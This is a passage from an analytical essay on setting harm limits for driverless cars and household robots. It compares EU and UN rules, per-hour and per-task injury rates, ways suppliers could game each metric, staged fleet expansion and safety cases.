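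They add that raising the standard over time may be good practice. Human driving also gets safer. Scanlon and colleagues report 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 1976 and 1.20 in 2024. A limit fixed at the 1976 rate would now allow nearly three times as many deaths per mile as human drivers cause.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for cars that park themselves, but no harm rate or exposure unit. It defines a parking "trip", which would be a natural task to count. It limits speed to 30 km/h, requires the car to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, and leaves the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority. In one test, the car must stop for an object placed in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the object, which represents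 the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect.

Eight successful stops show that the car can stop in those places, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the eight were a random sample of such encounters, they would be consistent with a failure rate of 31%.

The 2022 rules, including the footnote, still apply to parking. If a parking trip takes three minutes, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death per 200 million trips. The hourly rate comes from vehicles on the open road, so it is a weak guide to what is acceptable in a car park.

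### Rules that rely on a safety case

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules centre on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft, only qualitative ones, such as a requirement that the system's driving must not cause a collision. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release.

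The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed clarification under which manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard, and no approach would be preferred. One manufacturer could compare its crash rate with that of a selected group of drivers. Another could use evidence of how its car behaves, such as whether it keeps a safe distance. Both might satisfy the rule, but a buyer would struggle to tell which car was safer.

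The UN adopted two versions of the rules. One is UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It isn't yet in force, because countries have six months from 30 July to object to it (United Nations, 2026), although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries, including the United States, can decide not to adopt. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that can't incorporate it only has to give written notice of the reason.

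Waymo also decides on releases by reviewing several kinds of evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes a readiness review before deployment, followed by monitoring to check that the cars still meet the metrics the approval was based on. In 2025, the company published twelve criteria for approving a new software release, including collision-avoidance testing and predicted collision risk. It didn't publish the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how close a release came to failing.

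Robot safety standards don't set a maximum injury rate either. ISO 12100 requires designers to assess each hazard and reduce the risk, first through the design itself, then with guards and other protective devices, and finally with warnings. For industrial robots, ISO 10218 adds the contact limits described earlier and requires reliable safety functions such as emergency stops. The 2011 edition normally required those functions to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

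That figure counts failures of a safety function, not deaths, although it looks similar to the EU's hourly figure. An emergency stop can fail without hurting anyone if nobody is nearby, and a robot can pour boiling water on someone while its emergency stop is working.

### Converting miles to hours

To compare the EU figure with US road deaths, an analyst has to assume an average speed:

1.20 deaths per 100 million miles × 30 mph = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

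At that speed, the EU figure is 72% below the US average. The table shows how the comparison changes with speed.

| Average speed | US average, deaths per 10 million hours | EU figure, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 15 mph | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| 30 mph | 3.6 | 0.33 |
| 60 mph | 7.2 | 0.17 |

The EU figure would allow a city taxi averaging 15 mph four times as many deaths per mile as a freeway truck averaging 60 mph. It matches the US average at about 8 mph and is laxer below that speed. The table varies only the speed, but real death rates per mile also depend on the type of road, so the rows don't describe actual taxis or trucks.

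The average speed also depends on which hours the company counts. If a taxi drives at 20 mph but spends half its operating time waiting for passengers, it averages 10 mph when the waiting time is included. Including it would double the deaths per mile that the hourly limit allows. A regulator who sets an hourly limit should therefore say whether waiting counts, and publish the speed used to derive the limit from road data.

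### Risk to one person and total harm

The same hourly rate can mean a small risk to each household and many deaths across a country. A robot that causes 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and runs for 1,000 hours a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone each year. A million such robots would kill about 100 people a year.

With 1,500 machines, the expected number of deaths would be 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. The EU's small-series scheme caps registrations of each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 a year. This roughly limits total harm, although the fleet can grow by another 1,500 every year. The 2026 amendment removes the cap for cars that park themselves, so the rate per trip will matter more.

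A regulator can work backwards from a tolerable risk to one person:

hourly limit = tolerable yearly risk ÷ hours a year that the person spends near the machine

The UK's Health and Safety Executive has long used a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public, and regards 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For someone who spends 1,000 hours a year near a robot, these limits are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The EU's figure would therefore be at the lax end of this range for a home robot, whose risk falls mostly on one person. A driverless car spreads its risk over thousands of other road users, so the same figure would mean a much lower risk for each of them.

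The calculation should use the hours of the person who spends the most time near the robot. Suppose a robot spends 900 hours a year near a bedridden man and 50 hours near each of three relatives. The average is about 260 hours per person, and a limit based on the average would be more than three times too lax for him.

A cap on total harm gives a second limit:

hourly limit = most deaths tolerated a year ÷ (machines × hours per machine)

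If a country tolerates 10 deaths a year from a million robots that each run for 1,000 hours a year, the limit is 10⁻⁸ deaths per robot-hour. A tolerable yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 for someone who is near one of the robots for all of its 1,000 hours gives the same limit. The individual risk sets the stricter limit when there are fewer than a million robots, and the national cap of 10 deaths does when there are more. At 10 million robots, the cap would require 10⁻⁹ deaths per robot-hour.

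The main objection to a cap is that it could stop a machine that saves lives. If a million robots killed 10 people a year but prevented 50 fatal falls from ladders, blocking another million would probably lead to more deaths. A regulator could cap net deaths instead, but would then have to rely on an estimate of deaths prevented, probably from the supplier. The people who benefit may also differ from those put at risk. For example, a robot could spare a homeowner from climbing a ladder but expose a visiting child to some of the new risk. It seems better for the cap to trigger an independent review than an automatic ban.

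### Comparing four possible limits

Actuaries have a similar problem when they choose what to base an insurance premium on. Scanlon and colleagues cite two of the actuaries' criteria: the measure should be directly proportional to the expected loss, and it should be objective and cheap to obtain and verify. A deployment threshold also has to be hard for a supplier to game, and someone has to be able to check before release whether a system meets it.

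| Limit on | Tracks the risk people bear? | Easy to audit? | Hard to game? | Testable before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per task | Only if the number of tasks is known | Yes, with a fixed task list | No, without a fixed task list | Yes, for minor injuries |
| Injuries per action | Poorly | No, it needs the supplier's logs | No | Yes, for minor injuries |
| Injuries per hour | Well, if the hours are near people | Yes, for running hours | Partly | Yes, for minor injuries |
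| Severity-weighted harm per hour | Best, if people accept the weights | Only with medical records | Partly | No, if severe injuries dominate |

A supplier could meet these limits without preventing any injuries. Robot A could meet the limit of 10 injuries per 1,000 hours by slowing down from 60 tasks an hour to 50. It would then take 1,200 hours to do its 60,000 tasks and, at the same risk per task, would still injure 12 people. Robot B could meet the limit of 3 injuries per 10,000 tasks if its supplier split each task in two, which would halve its rate to 2.5. If the limit were 5 injuries per million actions, A could meet it by issuing commands half as long. Under a severity-weighted limit of 15 points per 1,000 hours, B would score 12 and pass if a fracture counted as 7 bruises, but score 21 and fail if it counted as 16.

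The regulator can prevent the last problem by fixing the weights in advance, but somebody still has to grade the injuries. A supplier who recorded a hairline fracture as a bruise would remove most of B's score.

Hours are the easiest denominator to audit. An inspector can read running time from a meter and compare it with the robot's electricity use. Hours near people are harder to check because they require a sensor log and an agreed zone. Ciuffo and colleagues expect manufacturers of driverless vehicles to include total distance and operating time in their yearly reports to EU authorities. The US crash-reporting order requires neither, so an American regulator couldn't enforce any of the four limits using those reports alone.

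A laboratory can run thousands of tasks before release, and the results can be used to test an hourly limit as easily as a per-task limit. If a robot completes 3,000 representative tasks without an injury, we can be 95% confident that its injury rate is below 1 in 1,000 tasks. At four minutes per task, the test takes 200 hours, so the same result puts the rate below 15 injuries per 1,000 hours with the same confidence.

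Compliance with a severity-weighted limit is the hardest to demonstrate. A robot that causes no fractures in a 1,000-hour test could still cause up to 3 per 1,000 hours in the long run. If a bruise counts as 1 point and a fracture as 16, fractures alone could add up to 48 points per 1,000 hours to the robot's severity-weighted rate.

Per-action limits have few advantages outside engineering teams. A better choice for public rules is to limit serious injuries per hour the agent spends near people, and all injuries per task, using a task list that the supplier didn't write.

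### Example limits for a household robot

The limits below use invented numbers for illustration. They assume that each year a robot does 6,000 tasks and spends 1,000 hours with somebody within reach. A serious injury is a death or any injury that keeps a person in hospital for more than 24 hours.

| Measure | Limit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | 1 per million person-present hours | One a year per 1,000 robots |
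| Injuries that need at least first aid | Fewer per task than people cause | Human baseline of 2 per 10,000 tasks |
| Fleet total | 50 serious injuries a year | Review before any further expansion |

Each limit covers a weakness in the others. A robot that works slowly takes more hours to do the same number of tasks, which lowers its injuries per hour but not its injuries per task. A robot that waits for people to leave the kitchen before working reduces its injuries per task and the total number of people hurt, but not its injuries per person-present hour. If the fleet grows, the number of people hurt rises even when both rates stay the same, so the third limit is needed.

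The operator could start with 100 homes for a year, which would give 600,000 tasks. People doing the same tasks would cause about 120 injuries that need first aid. To show that the robot does better, the operator needs the whole 95% interval around the robot's count to be below 120, which means no more than 98 injuries. A robot that is really 40% safer than people would almost certainly pass, while one that is 20% safer would pass about six times in ten. These estimates assume that the baseline is exact and the injuries are independent. If a few households account for most of the injuries, the operator will need more homes. Injuries to people who finish jobs that the robot refused or abandoned should count against the robot.

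The pilot can't show that the robot meets the limit on serious injuries. With none in 100,000 person-present hours, the true rate could still be 30 per million, or 30 times the limit. The operator can use the fleet cap to decide how far to expand while this uncertainty remains:

largest next fleet = 50 ÷ (upper 95% limit per hour × 1,000 hours per robot)

| Robots in use for a year | Serious injuries | Upper limit per million hours | Largest next fleet |
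|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 17,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.3 | 167,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.92 | 55,000 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 1.44 | No expansion |

If nobody is seriously hurt, this rule lets the fleet grow about 17-fold at each stage, although the operator in the table grows it only tenfold. Once the fleet reaches 10,000 robots, a year of data is enough to test the limit on serious injuries, and the robot passes if there are four or fewer. A robot with a true rate of 0.2 per million hours would pass about 95% of the time, one at 0.5 would pass 44%, and one exactly at the limit would pass 3%. As with any such test, the operator has to fix the length of each stage in advance.

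Above 50,000 robots, the cap requires a rate below 1 per million hours. With a million robots, it would require 0.05 per million hours. A company that expects to sell that many should design for the lower rate from the start, because it may be hard to make a finished robot 20 times safer.

After the pilot, the data can't rule out a 3% yearly chance of a serious injury in each home, so the first customers accept a risk that nobody has measured well. The operator could reduce this risk by starting with light loads, low speeds and homes without young children. Good results there wouldn't show that the robot is safe around a toddler, so homes with young children would need their own small first stage. A major software update should also go to a small part of the fleet first.

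While serious injuries are too rare to count, the operator can watch for warning signs. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on such signs for driverless cars, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would indicate more danger in a randomly chosen crash than in a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision scored 0.832.

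For a home robot, similar indicators might be its speed and its distance from the nearest person. A sudden change in either would be a good reason to pause expansion. An improvement would do little to justify expanding faster, because an indicator can rank situations well by risk without showing how many people will get hurt.

### The case for a safety case without numbers

A regulator could leave out all of these limits and require only a safety case. The strongest reason to do so is that a supplier can't demonstrate a low rate of serious injuries before release. If the limit were 1 serious injury per million hours, a supplier with 100,000 hours of data would have to rely on modelling, and the result would depend mostly on the model's assumptions. In a safety case, the supplier explains how the robot detects a child, what it does when a camera fails, and what evidence supports each answer,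 so a reviewer can challenge the claims one at a time.

An average rate can also hide a danger to a small group. Suppose 1% of homes include someone in a wheelchair, and the robot causes serious injuries in those homes at 50 times the limit and none anywhere else. Its overall rate would be half the limit, so it would pass. A good safety case would list wheelchair users as a group the robot has to detect, and a reviewer would ask for tests that include them.

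Numerical limits also need data that may not exist. Ciuffo and colleagues accept expert judgement where accident data aren't detailed enough, and data on household accidents per task are even scarcer. Sidley points out that countries can adapt a safety case to their own legal systems. For instance, European authorities approve vehicles before sale, while US manufacturers certify their own.

The drawback of a safety case is that the supplier writes it and profits if the regulator accepts it. Two authorities could also read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. The EU regulation and an earlier UN regulation use *safety* to mean the absence of unreasonable risk, but *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that neither makes clear whether this covers broader kinds of harm.

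A safety case without numbers also gives an operator no clear point at which to stop expanding. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report safety problems after release, which should show how many people get hurt. But without a limit set in advance, a company with thousands of orders to fill can easily argue after the fifth serious injury that five is not too many.

It would be reasonable to rely mainly on the safety case for the first 100 homes and on numerical limits after that. The supplier could include the limits in the safety case before the first sale. For the household robot, the supplier would commit to halting expansion if five or more serious injuries occurred in the first 10 million person-present hours at the 10,000-robot stage. An independent reviewer would then decide whether the robots already in homes should keep running.
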